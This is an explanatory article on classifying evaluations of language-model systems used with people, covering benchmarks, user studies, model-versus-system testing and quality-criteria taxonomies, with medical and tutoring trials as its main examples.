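# How evaluations of language-model systems used with people are classified

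## What an evaluation is and why evaluations are classified

An evaluation of an AI system is a procedure that turns evidence about the system into a judgment, such as a score, a ranking or a written finding. A company may evaluate a chatbot before deciding whether to release it, and a hospital before deciding whether to buy it. The evidence may be a set of exam answers, the opinions of doctors, or a record of what several hundred people did with the chatbot. People who report the results often use the same few words, especially "accuracy", for all these kinds of evidence. Classifying evaluations means sorting them by how they work, so that a reader can tell what a reported figure measures.

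### Models, benchmarks and user studies

A large language model is an AI model trained on large amounts of text to perform language tasks, such as translating or summarising. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes a model from a system, which combines one or more models with other components. The model alone takes in text and produces text. People nearly always use a system such as ChatGPT, which combines a model such as GPT-4o with a chat window, standing instructions from the developer, filters, and often tools and memory.

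A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare models or systems. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, describes a benchmark as a task and a metric that together represent a phenomenon of interest. In GSM8K, for example, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer grade-school math word problems, and the metric is exact match, which gives credit only if an answer is the same as the reference answer. A benchmark like this runs without people using the system, so it is cheap and easy to repeat.

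In a user study, researchers recruit people, give them the system and a task to do with it, and record what happens. Many user studies add a control group, whose members do the same task without the system or with a different one. If the researchers assign people to the groups at random, the groups should differ only by chance, apart from the system, so a large difference in results is probably due to the system. Such studies take weeks or months, and medical ones usually need approval from an ethics board.

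### Evaluation as a mapping

Benchmarks and user studies look so unlike each other that it helps to have one definition that covers both. Xuan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive Evaluation Requires a Design Science*, write an evaluation as a mapping:

E: X → Y

In words: the procedure E takes admissible evidence, X, and returns a judgment, Y. X is the set of everything the evaluator is willing to accept as evidence. Y is the set of possible verdicts, which may be scores, rankings, pass-or-fail decisions, diagnostic reports or qualitative judgments. For a multiple-choice exam of 1,000 questions, one piece of evidence x is the list of the chatbot's 1,000 answers, and the procedure is a count:

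E(x) = (number of answers that match the key) / 1,000

With 900 matches, E(x) is 0.90.

Xuan and colleagues explicitly allow E to use human judges, alone or alongside automated checks, although they call it an "autonomous" program. Human judges do not fit the notation exactly, because a mapping in the strict sense returns one output for each input, and two doctors can disagree about the same reply. The notation is best read as a way to identify an evaluation's inputs, its outputs and the process that connects them.

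It is useful mainly because it implies that nothing outside X can affect the result. Suppose two chatbots choose the same answer to every exam question, but one adds a clear explanation and the other adds a page of jargon. If X contains only the chosen answers, both must receive the same score, which cannot support any claim about which chatbot a patient would understand. The procedure, E, also limits what a result can show. Xuan and colleagues, whose main subject is interactive evaluation (judging how a system behaves over a whole exchange), point out that a benchmark can record every step a system takes and still score only whether the system finished the task. X then contains evidence about how the system recovered from its mistakes, but E does not use it.

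The definition also settles some borderline cases. A company that stores six months of conversations has evidence, but it has an evaluation only when somebody applies a procedure to those records and reaches a verdict. Research into a model's inner workings is harder to place. *Paradigms of AI Evaluation* (Burden, Tešić and colleagues, 2025) defines AI evaluation as measuring and anticipating the behaviour of AI systems and their effects on society, in order to inform decisions about their use, and it excludes such research. The mapping would include it if it ended in a judgment. This disagreement matters little for systems used with people, since the evidence is almost always behaviour. The paper's mention of decisions is still relevant, because whether 90% is good enough depends on what somebody means to do with the result.

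### One chatbot, five evaluations

Take an invented chatbot that gives health advice. A person describes some symptoms, and the chatbot suggests possible causes and recommends a course of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Five evaluations of it, also invented, carry the letters A to E. (Evaluation E is simply the fifth, and has nothing to do with the E of the formula.)

| Evaluation | Evidence | Procedure | What "90% accurate" means |
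|---|---|---|---|
| A | Answers to 1,000 medical exam questions | A script counts the answers that exactly match the key | 900 answers match |
| B | 500 replies to written health questions | An LLM judge, meaning a language model with instructions to rate outputs, marks each reply acceptable or not | The LLM judge accepts 450 replies |
| C | 100 replies to written health questions | Ten doctors grade every reply, and the majority view decides | Most of the doctors call 90 replies accurate |
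| D | The decisions of 200 people who use the chatbot for an hour on a described illness, and of a control group without it | Researchers check each decision against the correct one and compare the groups | 180 of the 200 users choose the right course of action |
| E | Records from the six months after release | Staff compare the chatbot's advice with the later diagnosis, where the records contain one | The advice fits the diagnosis in 90% of those cases |

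The developer could announce that "the chatbot is 90% accurate" based on a real result from any of these evaluations, but each result would support a different claim. Evaluation A supports a claim about exam questions, where the relevant facts have already been selected and put in order, which patients don't do. B and C test replies in ordinary prose, which is closer to the chatbot's intended use. However, B measures whether another language model accepts the replies, and a separate comparison is needed to find out whether doctors would accept them too. In C, doctors grade the replies, but no patient has to understand or act on them.

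D measures people's decisions, and its 90% means little without the control group's figure for comparison. The chatbot added two percentage points if 88% of the control group also chose correctly, but thirty if only 60% did. The participants in D are also imagining an illness that somebody described to them. E has real patients but no control group, and its 90% covers only people whose diagnosis was recorded. It leaves out anyone whom the chatbot wrongly reassured and who never came back.

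A large trial shows how far apart such figures can be. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 UK adults written medical scenarios from a set of ten and asked them what might be wrong and what they should do. Three doctors had agreed on the right course of action for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or, in the control group, whatever they would normally use at home. When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. Participants who used those models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, and the control group did better than that. The researchers used the same lists of conditions throughout, but the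 first result measured the models' own answers, while the second measured the answers people gave after talking to the models.

The same trial included an evaluation similar to evaluation A. Bean and colleagues took 236 questions about the relevant conditions from MedQA, a benchmark of medical licensing questions, and compared the models' scores with the results of the people who had used them. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the benchmark while the people using it scored below 20%. In the Science News article *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*, Adam Mahdi, whose laboratory ran the trial, said that the AI has the medical knowledge but "people struggle to get useful advice from it".

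The models in the trial are now old. According to The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026), an OpenAI spokesperson said that the company's current models answer health questions significantly better than the one in the trial, and cited internal data on how often models make common mistakes. That is a good reason not to apply the 34.5% to today's chatbots. But data on the mistakes in a model's answers are evidence of the kind in A, B and C. The gap between what a model can answer correctly and what its users take away may well have narrowed, but finding out would require another study with users.

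Even among studies of type D, the claim a study can support depends on what it compares. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) reports a randomized trial that ran in the Google Health app from November 2025 to May 2026. The trial tested whether a structured AI agent helps patients prepare for a medical appointment better than a chatbot with minimal instructions does. Because every group in the comparison used AI, the trial can show that one design works better than the other, but not that either works better than pen and paper.

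### What a classification is for

One use of a classification is to tell which results are comparable, since evaluations that share a name may measure different things. Belz, Mille and Thomson (2025), in *The QCET Taxonomy of Standard Quality Criterion Names and Definitions*, warn that two experiments which both report "fluency" do not necessarily assess the same aspect of quality. Similarly, Bordes, Ross and colleagues (2025), in *Eval Factsheets*, point out that benchmarks of "reasoning capability" may test incompatible things. The word "evaluation" itself also has different meanings. Burden and colleagues note that regulators run "capability evaluations" to learn whether a system is safe to deploy, while companies that adopt AI use the phrase for tests of whether a system can automate a particular job. They also find two senses of "evaluation" in the EU's AI Act, measuring what a model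 can do and identifying risks.

Evaluations by human judges have the same problem. An earlier paper, *Disentangling the Properties of Human Evaluation Methods* (Belz, Mille and Howcroft, 2020), concluded that it was generally unclear which of them were comparable. This also affects automatic metrics, because researchers in language technology treat human evaluation as the standard for checking them.

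A classification also helps people design a study by laying out the choices before they spend money. Bordes and colleagues distinguish four purposes: improving a system during development, selecting among competing systems, deciding whether a system is ready for deployment, and advancing scientific understanding. Different purposes call for different evaluations. A team that adjusts its chatbot every day needs fast results and detailed information about errors, which A and B can supply overnight. A team about to release the chatbot to the public should care more about rare and dangerous failures, which an average over 1,000 exam questions can hide completely.

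Classifying evaluations also shows what nobody has tested. When Burden and colleagues sorted more than 125 papers on AI evaluation into six broad approaches, benchmarking accounted for 57% of them and studies of real-world impact for 3.2%, or four papers. They chose the papers for variety, so these percentages are not estimates for the whole field. The imbalance is consistent with Bean and colleagues' review of 445 benchmarks, in which 81.3% used exact match for at least part of their scoring, 17.1% used an LLM judge, 13.0% used human ratings, and fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. Classification can also show gaps in the testing of a single product. A developer who had run only A, B and C would see that no member of the public had yet used the chatbot in any of them.

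The last purpose of classification is to help researchers repeat evaluations. Thomson, Reiter and Belz, in *Common Flaws in Running Human Evaluation Experiments in NLP*, describe a coordinated effort to re-run experiments in which people had judged language software. They found flaws in every experiment they selected, including code that loaded the wrong outputs and participants excluded for reasons that had not been set in advance. A classification can prompt researchers to write down details that a second team needs to repeat the work, though it will not catch a mistake such as loading the wrong file. Bordes and colleagues say these details often go unrecorded, including the choice of judge and the checks for whether test questions had leaked into a model's training data.

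### Classifications, benchmark lists and risk lists

Unlike a list of benchmarks, which catalogues particular tests, a classification describes properties that any evaluation has, including evaluations that are not benchmarks, such as D and E. Bordes and colleagues make this distinction between HELM, a large suite of language-model tests that standardises how to carry out certain evaluations, and their own documentation scheme, which standardises how to describe any evaluation, including HELM.

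A list of risks sets out what might go wrong but not how anyone would find out. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines risk as the combination of the probability and the severity of a harm, and has separate entries for malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks (those that come from AI's effects on how people and institutions behave). Suppose the developer worries that the chatbot will tell someone having a heart attack to rest. The developer could get four kinds of evidence about this one risk by adding exam questions on the subject to A, asking the doctors in C to look for such replies, counting the users in D who decide to stay at home, or searching the records in E. D could also measure whether people found the chatbot pleasant to use, which lists of risks don't include. Some researchers use "evals" only for tests of safety and dangerous capabilities, but "evaluation" here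 covers those and everything else that fits the mapping.

### Five questions to ask of any evaluation

This classification sorts evaluations by five questions from *SPHERE* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), which provides a form for recording how researchers evaluated a system. What does the evaluation examine? How does it measure this? Who or what takes part and judges? When does it happen, and for how long? How did the researchers validate it, that is, what reason is there to trust the result?

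The questions have short answers for evaluation A. It examines the chatbot's exam answers, using a script that runs for a few minutes before release and counts exact matches. So far, there is no evidence that exam marks predict good advice. The answers for evaluation D are longer, because the people in the study both use the chatbot and make the decisions that the researchers mark. The sections below take the questions in order. The "what" question has two parts, the thing examined and the standard of quality, because two evaluations can examine the same chatbot but use different standards for what would make it better.

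## What is examined: the model, the system, or people using it

An evaluation of a health chatbot could examine the language model inside it, the finished product, or the people who use it. A result for one of these may not hold for another, even with the same test questions.

### The model and the system

In a model-level evaluation, a researcher sends text directly to a language model and judges the text it returns. Researchers usually send the text through an API (application programming interface), which lets one program send requests to another. In a system-level evaluation, the researcher tests the finished product, including everything between the user's words and the reply on the screen.

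Ma and colleagues divide such a system into a model, a user interface, and the logic that converts what the user enters into input for the model. In the health chatbot, the interface is the chat window, with its buttons and its reminder that the chatbot is not a doctor. The logic combines the user's message with the developer's standing instructions (the "system prompt"), the conversation so far, and perhaps notes from earlier conversations. More logic may block a reply that a filter marks as dangerous, or shorten a long one, before the interface displays anything.

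The EU's AI Act separates models from systems in much the same way. A model is an essential component of an AI system but is not a system by itself, because it lacks other components, such as a user interface. Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models must evaluate those models, while the rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring, apply to systems. A company that builds a hiring tool on another developer's model must therefore still assess its tool, however thoroughly the developer tested the model.

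### How results change when the model does not

Changing only the standing instructions can change a result. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* compared three versions of a chatbot with the same model (Gemini 2.5 Flash) and screens. The control version had short instructions to answer health questions, avoid diagnosis and keep a summary. The other two, the structured versions, had instructions to ask about the visit, explain what to expect, answer questions, suggest topics to raise and write the summary, in that order. Clinicians who did not know the study's design rated every step of the preparation as comprehensive in 67.2% of conversations with the structured versions, compared with 50.6% with the control. Among participants who answered a survey, 73.8% felt prepared after using a structured version, compared with 57.0% in the control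 group.

Any benchmark score for Gemini 2.5 Flash would have been the same for all three versions, so it could not have predicted these differences. The exact size of the differences is less certain, because the clinicians reviewed only conversations in which the participant had finished preparing, and only 460 of the 866 conversations have survey answers.

A researcher's instructions can have the same kind of effect as a developer's. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, gave five models a written description of an asthma attack that called for emergency care. In one condition, the models had to choose one of four lettered options, ranging from monitoring at home to going to an emergency department. In the other, they could answer freely. Each model had 25 attempts per condition. With lettered options,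 GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care 4 times and Gemini 3.1 Pro never did, but both recommended it all 25 times when they could answer freely. Two Claude models recommended it every time in both conditions.

Prose answers do not necessarily show a model's true ability. In a second experiment, six models answered 60 cases from an earlier test of the product ChatGPT Health. Their accuracy was 81.8% in the original exam format and 78.7% when the cases were rewritten as ordinary patients' messages and the models answered in prose. Accuracy was highest, at 84.4%, when the models had to answer those same messages with a letter. Some of the difference may come from the scoring, since two of the six models also translated each prose answer into one of the four letters. On the emergency cases, every prose answer scored as too mild had recommended same-day care.

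The largest comparison of models with finished products is *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026). Between March and May 2026, they sent questions from nine benchmarks to seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, both through the API and through the ordinary chat website. They asked each question five times by each route, with memory switched off and, where possible, tools such as web search also switched off. All seven versions scored lower through the website, by an average of 3.4 percentage points. The widest gap was 28.4 points, for Claude Haiku 4.5 on a test that presents a dispute from opposite sides and checks whether the chatbot agrees with the user both times.

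Which product scored higher also depended on whether the products were tested through the API or the website. On a benchmark of social bias, GPT 5.4 Thinking scored higher than GPT 5.3 Instant through the API (92.8% to 91.5%) but lower through the website (90.8% to 93.9%). The API and website rankings were more alike when the products' scores were further apart. The correlation between the rankings, where 1 means the same order, was 0.96 on a benchmark with scores from about 12% to 63%, but 0.11 on one with scores from about 92% to 96%. A buyer can therefore put some trust in a large difference between API scores, but very little in a difference of one or two points.

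Wang and colleagues tried to reproduce the websites' behaviour by adding versions of the companies' system prompts that had circulated publicly. The typical gap in accuracy, ignoring its direction, fell only from 6.5 to 6.4 points, so most of it must have another cause. One possibility is that the website and the API were not running exactly the same model, since the companies do not disclose whether they do. The study is therefore weaker evidence than the Google trial that one model can produce different results. For the same reason, outsiders who test a model through the API cannot be sure what the public is using.

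There is less evidence about the interface alone. *StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026), a study of AI tutoring, found that students in mathematics sessions sent more messages when replies came faster, and that students who sent more messages answered more practice questions correctly. A slow chat window might therefore reduce learning even if the replies are good. But the students had different models as tutors, so speed may not have been the cause.

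### Adding people and society

A test of the finished product may still involve no users. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) proposes three layers of evaluation, two of which extend beyond the system itself. The capability layer covers AI systems and their technical parts, including outputs, filters and training data. The human interaction layer covers how a system affects the people who use it, whether it works for them, and which groups it works for. The systemic impact layer covers effects on wider systems, such as society, the economy and the natural environment.

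In the case of misinformation, for example, a capability test can measure how often a system produces false statements. Finding out whether people believe those statements requires a study of human interaction, because belief depends on the reader and on how the application presents the statements. Whether public trust in the media falls as a result also depends on social norms and on institutions such as fact-checkers, which studies of individual users would not cover.

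The line between model and system falls inside the first of these layers, as the health chatbot illustrates:

| What is examined | An example with the health chatbot | Layer in Weidinger and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Send descriptions of symptoms through the API and grade the replies | Capability |
| The system | Send the same descriptions through the finished product, with its filters and memory | Capability |
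| People using the system | Compare the decisions of people with and without the chatbot | Human interaction |
| Society | Find out whether needless visits to emergency departments rise or fall across a region | Systemic impact |

A developer who runs 10,000 scripted questions through the finished product has evaluated the system but has no direct evidence of how people use it. Readers can miss this when the evaluation is called "system-level", because the term sounds as if it includes the user.

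Weidinger and colleagues stress that the layers have no fixed order and that their boundaries are gradual. For example, testers who try to make a chatbot give dangerous advice get evidence about capability from the advice they obtain and about human interaction from the effort they needed. Weidinger and colleagues also surveyed the safety evaluations they knew of by October 2023 and found that most belonged to the capability layer.

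A trial in Kenya falls between the second and third layers. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports that researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers (health workers who diagnose and treat patients) in 16 clinics to use electronic medical records with or without help from a language model. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which occurred in 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other. After statistical adjustment, the odds of failure with AI were 0.77 times those without it, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.55 to 1.08, which includes both a sizeable benefit and a slight harm. The officers used the software, but the trial measured outcomes in their patients, who may never have seen it, so in effect it examined care in clinics that have an AI system.

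### Why a model score cannot settle a claim about use

Developers often have only a model score when they want to make a claim about use. The argument that the score is not enough runs as follows:

1. A claim about use, such as "this chatbot helps people decide whether to see a doctor", concerns an outcome that people produce with a system.
2. Besides the model, that outcome depends on what people tell the system, how the system handles it, and what people do with the reply.
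3. A model-level test removes these factors or fixes them. The researcher writes a complete question, and the person who would act on the answer is missing.
4. The effect of the missing factors varies between models, tasks and groups of users, so nobody can correct for it with a fixed adjustment.

A model's score alone is therefore not enough to decide whether a claim about use is true. The first three premises are hard to dispute, so the argument depends mainly on the fourth. If users always scored ten points below the model, a buyer could subtract ten from the model's score to predict theirs. If the gap varied but the better model always had the more successful users, a buyer could still use the scores to choose between two models. The fourth premise needs evidence that the gap varies and that the better model does not always have the more successful users.

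The usual defence of model tests is that a developer can run one cheaply overnight, everybody can use the same questions, and the result arrives before anyone has been harmed. Weidinger and colleagues accept much of this. They call capability evaluation critical but insufficient, and value it as an early sign of possible harm. It is also hard for researchers to complete studies with users before the models change. Northcutt and colleagues report that between May and September 2026, while their own study was under way or in preparation, Google's Gemini Flash went from version 3.5 to 3.8, and its score on one benchmark rose from 76% to 89%.

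These are good reasons to run model tests, but they don't contradict any of the four premises. A model that cannot recognise a heart attack from a clear description is unlikely to help a frightened user recognise one. A low score can therefore justify stopping early, but a high score doesn't establish that the model would help people who use it.

### What people achieve with a model

The medical trial by Bean and colleagues supports the fourth premise. Participants who used a model named relevant conditions far less often than the models did alone, and they were no better than the control group at choosing what to do. The researchers found that people and models exchanged incomplete information in their conversations, and that people had difficulty using the models' suggestions. A benchmark that supplies all the symptoms and grades the model's first answer would miss both problems.

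Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025), in *ChatBench*, made a closer comparison by turning benchmark questions into conversations. They took 396 questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning from MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions. In the main study, 650 online workers answered some questions alone and others after talking to either GPT-4o or a much smaller model, Llama-3.1-8b. They earned a bonus of ten cents for each correct answer. The researchers also put every question to each model 50 times without a user. (The design extends the HALIE experiments of 2023, in which people answered 30 MMLU questions interactively.)

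When the models answered alone in free text, GPT-4o was 25 percentage points more accurate than Llama. Among people using the models, the difference was nine points if they went straight to the chatbot and five if they first tried the question themselves. A model's accuracy on a question also did not reliably predict its users' accuracy on that question. The correlation between the two was about 0.45. If they had differed only through chance in a limited sample, it should have been around 0.9.

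The conversations help to explain why. Users entered the question more or less as written, received an answer and submitted it in only 34% of them. Chang and colleagues also looked at more than 300 conversations about questions that GPT-4o always answered correctly alone but that the user got wrong. GPT-4o had given the user the correct answer in just 36% of these, so most of these users had not ignored a correct answer. In the others it gave a wrong answer or no clear answer, and users had often asked a related but vaguer question, for instance by omitting information needed to solve a mathematics problem.

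People also made up for the models' mistakes. GPT-4o's users did worse than the model alone on 57% of questions and better on 15%, but Llama's users did worse on 39% and better on 44%. A fixed adjustment would be wrong for at least one of the two models. The study is limited because the researchers told participants which questions to ask about, used another copy of GPT-4o to classify the conversations, and tested models that are now old. Newer models may be better at asking for missing information, which would narrow the gap, but we can't predict from the old scores by how much.

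Some studies measure only how much people gain from having AI and leave out the model's own score. The common word for this is "uplift", which *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) defines as a change in human capability or performance attributable to AI access. In safety research, the term usually refers to the worry that AI could make dangerous work easier for untrained people.

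*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. For eight weeks, they attempted a series of practical biology tasks without a teacher. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3. Models of this generation did well on written biology benchmarks, but 5.2% of the group with models completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet-only group. The difference was not statistically significant.

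The trial is reasonable evidence against a very large effect from the models in mid-2025, but it could easily have missed a moderate one. The researchers had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the group with models to succeed. Because so few people in either group finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. People with models did get further through the intermediate steps, and a later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that models made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is also weak evidence about the much stronger models of late 2026.

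Novices gained far more on computer-based tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that access to language models raised their accuracy on written and coding tasks in biology from about 5% to over 17%. The two studies differ in too many ways to isolate a cause, but one likely reason is that much laboratory skill is manual and visual. Participants in both of Hong and colleagues' groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, above any single language model. A claim about uplift therefore needs to specify the task as well as the model and the users.

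Of the large studies with users, *StudentBench* tested the newest models. In summer 2026, Northcutt and colleagues measured how much 2,383 students improved on questions like those in the GRE, an American entrance exam for graduate courses. Each student took a test, spent an hour with an AI tutor, a human tutor or videos unrelated to the exam, and then took a second test without help. The 13 AI tutors were based on models that included GPT-5.5 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

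Students with AI tutors gained 6.15 percentage points more than those who watched videos, or between one and a half and two more correct answers out of 27. They gained 0.58 points less than students with human tutors. The 90% confidence interval for this difference ran from 2.18 points less to 1.03 more, well within the 4.09-point margin the researchers had set for equivalence. The researchers could not establish equivalence for the verbal section alone. The control group did no exam practice during the hour, so the study does not show whether an AI tutor is better than an hour with a good textbook.

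This is a much better result for people with AI than the one in the medical trial. The models were newer, but the system may have helped too. It gave each tutor the student's mistakes from the first test, so students did not have to work out and describe what they needed, which was part of the difficulty for Bean and colleagues' participants. A model's price was also a poor predictor of how much students learned. Gemini 3.5 Flash produced about the same gain as GPT-5.5 Pro at one-twentieth of the cost.

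### The case for evaluating people and AI together

These studies support testing people and AI together whenever the claim is about people. Another reason to do so is that developers tend to improve what they measure. A benchmark that supplies every symptom and scores the final answer gives a chatbot no credit for asking how long the pain has lasted or for noticing that the user has misunderstood. A test of the patient's decision would give credit for both. A broader version of the argument holds that testing people with AI, rather than AI against people, rewards products that make workers better at their jobs instead of products that replace them. This is plausible, but developers also have to satisfy customers, so benchmarks are only one influence on what they build.

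Apart from cost, the main practical objection to studying people using a system is that the results depend on whom the researchers recruit. Experienced users may get far more from a chatbot than beginners, so two sound studies of the same product can produce different results. Random assignment makes the comparison within each study fair, but a developer who wants to know how well the product works for beginners still has to recruit beginners.

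A harder objection is that the person may have no reason to take part if the AI does better alone. Trials with doctors make this objection serious. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises one by Goh and colleagues (2024), in which GPT-4 did well alone, but doctors with access to it did not reason significantly better than doctors with conventional resources. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors who worked with AI outperformed those with conventional resources, but working together was not clearly better than using the AI alone.

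Whether to examine the model, the system or people using it depends on the task. If the task is to interpret a finished case file, a hospital could in principle leave it to the AI, and the relevant evidence would then be the AI's own score, along with evidence about who would catch its errors. For a health chatbot, the AI's own score is not enough, because only the patient can describe the pain and decide to go to hospital.

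### Hard cases

To classify most evaluations, it helps to ask what another researcher would need to repeat them. An evaluation is model-level if the researcher would need only the model, the prompts and the settings, and system-level if they would also need the product.

By this test, even a bare chat window is a system. Wang and colleagues started a new chat for every question, with no history, and still found differences from the API. Tests of the model alone also depend on how the questions are asked. *ChatBench* tested models alone in two ways. The models' scores differed from their users' scores by 21 percentage points on average when the models had to answer with a single letter, but by 10 when they could answer in prose. A model-level score should therefore be reported with the prompt that produced it.

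A model with built-in search is harder to classify. Its answers depend on which pages the search engine finds that day, so an evaluation with live search examines a system. But writing a good query and picking out the relevant page are skills of the model, and a researcher can test them at model level by giving every model the same stored set of pages. Wang and colleagues could not switch off Gemini's search, so they added an instruction not to use it. They therefore tested a system that could still search, even if it usually followed the instruction.

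Many products contain several models. Suppose the health chatbot uses one model to collect symptoms, a second to suggest causes and a third to recommend what to do. If each is right 95% of the time, their errors are independent, and any error spoils the advice, then the system is right in

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.86

or about 86% of cases. If the third model can spot mistakes by the first two, the system may do better than that. If one model's error makes the next more likely to go wrong, the figure changes again. The three model scores cannot determine the system's score without knowledge of how the parts interact, although they do help to find the weak part when the whole performs badly.

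Finally, a researcher may test a live product with exam questions. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* used 30 medical scenarios, each written once with only symptoms and history and once with added findings such as laboratory results. In the test's best-known result, ChatGPT Health recommended care that was not urgent enough in 51.6% of emergencies. Fraile Navarro and colleagues explain that this figure represents 33 of 64 responses, from only four written cases with 16 variations each. The instructions also required the product to answer by letter and barred it from asking questions.

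This was a system-level evaluation, because it tested the real product, but it did not examine people using it. No patient took part, and the product was not allowed to ask questions that a patient could have answered. In the follow-up experiments, Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested other models through APIs because they could not get ChatGPT Health in Australia. They have good evidence that the format of such a test affects its result, but not that ChatGPT Health itself would have done better in another format.

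### Testing a system in practice

The most direct official guidance for developers and outside testers on testing a whole product is *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?*, which Singapore's AI safety institute (AISI) published in July 2026. Its central advice is to fit the test to the setting. For example, a general-purpose model might invent a historical fact, while a customer-service chatbot might invent a refund policy. A standard benchmark is unlikely to include the company's real policy to check the chatbot's answer against.

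The institute recommends starting with the risks of the particular product, including what would happen if a safeguard failed. Testers should then copy the conditions of real use, with the same memory, tools and filters, but isolate the test so it cannot affect live services. The test material should resemble the real task, so a tool that writes medical notes should be tested on records of consultations rather than multiple-choice questions. If the system can take actions, testers should check the steps it took, the outcome, and whether it did what it claims to have done.

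Singapore AISI also suggests two ways to decide whether a result is good enough. Some failures are unacceptable whatever the average score, and the developer has to fix them and test again. For the rest, testers can compare the system with its previous version, with human performance or with similar products.

The institute advises testers to access the system in the same way as its users, but gives an API as an example. That is reasonable if the API gives access to the complete product. For a consumer chatbot, Wang and colleagues' results suggest that the API may give access to something measurably different. The guidance also covers realistic prompts and simulated types of user more fully than recruiting real users, so a developer could follow most of it without finding out what people do with the replies.

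Fitting each test to one product also makes results harder to compare. Singapore AISI lists this as an unsolved problem and calls for shared reporting standards. Until those standards exist, a hospital choosing between two chatbots may have a careful report on each and still have to run its own test to learn which is better for its patients.

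## What counts as better: quality criteria and design goals

Suppose the developer of the health chatbot has to choose between two versions. One gives correct advice more often, and people enjoy talking to the other more. An evaluation of correctness and an evaluation of enjoyment would rank different versions higher, even with the same users and conversations, because they use different quality criteria. A quality criterion is the specific respect in which an evaluation rates one system as better than another.

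To identify it, Belz and colleagues ask: "What does this evaluation consider a better system to be?" The answer leaves out the details of the experiment, such as how many people took part. It also leaves out the evaluation mode, for instance whether researchers judge one system at a time or compare several, which is part of how they measure. The pieces fit together like this:

quality criterion + evaluation mode = evaluation measure

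evaluation measure + experiment design = evaluation method

Two evaluations can therefore have different methods and the same criterion, or similar methods and different criteria.

### Shared names and shared criteria

Three papers from 2020 reported results for "fluency". Yu and colleagues, who generated questions, wrote only that their judges were "judging the question fluency". Van de Cruys, who generated poetry, defined fluent text as "grammatical and syntactically well-formed". Pan and colleagues, who also generated questions, defined a fluent question as one that "follows the grammar and accords with the correct logic".

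The sentence "The tablet swallows the patient twice a day" would pass Van de Cruys's test because it is grammatical, but fail Pan's because it makes no sense. A long string of very short, repetitive sentences could pass both and still not flow. Belz and colleagues therefore classify Yu's criterion as fluency, Van de Cruys's as grammaticality, and Pan's as grammaticality plus coherence. Even the classification of Yu's criterion is partly a guess, and they say they might change it after seeing the question that Yu and colleagues put to the judges. If all three papers reported an improvement in fluency, a reader could not conclude that their systems had improved in the same way.

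Different kinds of studies can also use the same quality criterion. In 2002, Qu and Green asked eight users to book flights through a dialogue system and logged how long each dialogue took. In 2009, Xu and Mease compared two search algorithms. They paid people to describe a difficult search they had recently attempted, collected 100 of these tasks, and timed 200 other people who tried to complete them. The studies differ in size, tasks, and whether people held a dialogue with the system or typed in keywords. But in both, a system is better if it lets users finish a task more quickly, a criterion that Belz and colleagues call Task Completion Speed.

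A shared criterion does not make the numbers from two evaluations comparable. For example, subtracting search times from booking times would not give a useful result. Belz and colleagues expect two well-designed evaluations with the same criterion to give the same result, in most cases, about which of two systems is better, provided both test the same systems on the same task and data. They allow for exceptions because any experiment can give a wrong result.

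### How QCET sorts criteria

Belz and colleagues arrange criteria in a taxonomy called QCET (Quality Criteria for Evaluation Taxonomy). Its first level is the frame of reference, which is what the evaluator compares the output with.

| Frame of reference | What the evaluator needs besides the reply | Example of a criterion | Question about the health chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| The output alone | Nothing | Clarity | Is the reply clear? |
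| The input | The user's message | Relevance to Input | Does the reply deal with the symptoms the user described? |
| Target outputs | Reference answers like those in the training data | Classification Accuracy | Does the chatbot choose the course of action in the answer key? |
| Something external | For example, a user, a source of facts or another model | Task Completion Speed | How quickly do users reach a decision? |

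The second level is the type of quality. Correctness criteria are based on countable errors, such as spelling mistakes, so a perfect output has none. Goodness criteria also have a better and a worse end, but usually no point at which an output is perfect. A reply with no awkward phrases might still flow better with a different word. For feature criteria, neither end is better until somebody chooses one. Simple language suits a leaflet for patients, for example, but not every story.

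The difference between goodness criteria and features matters for systems that people talk to. Task Completion Speed is a goodness criterion, because users generally want to finish their tasks sooner. Interaction Completion Speed, which concerns the length of the whole conversation, is a feature. Belz and colleagues note that a shorter interaction is often better, but some developers may want to keep the user talking as long as possible.

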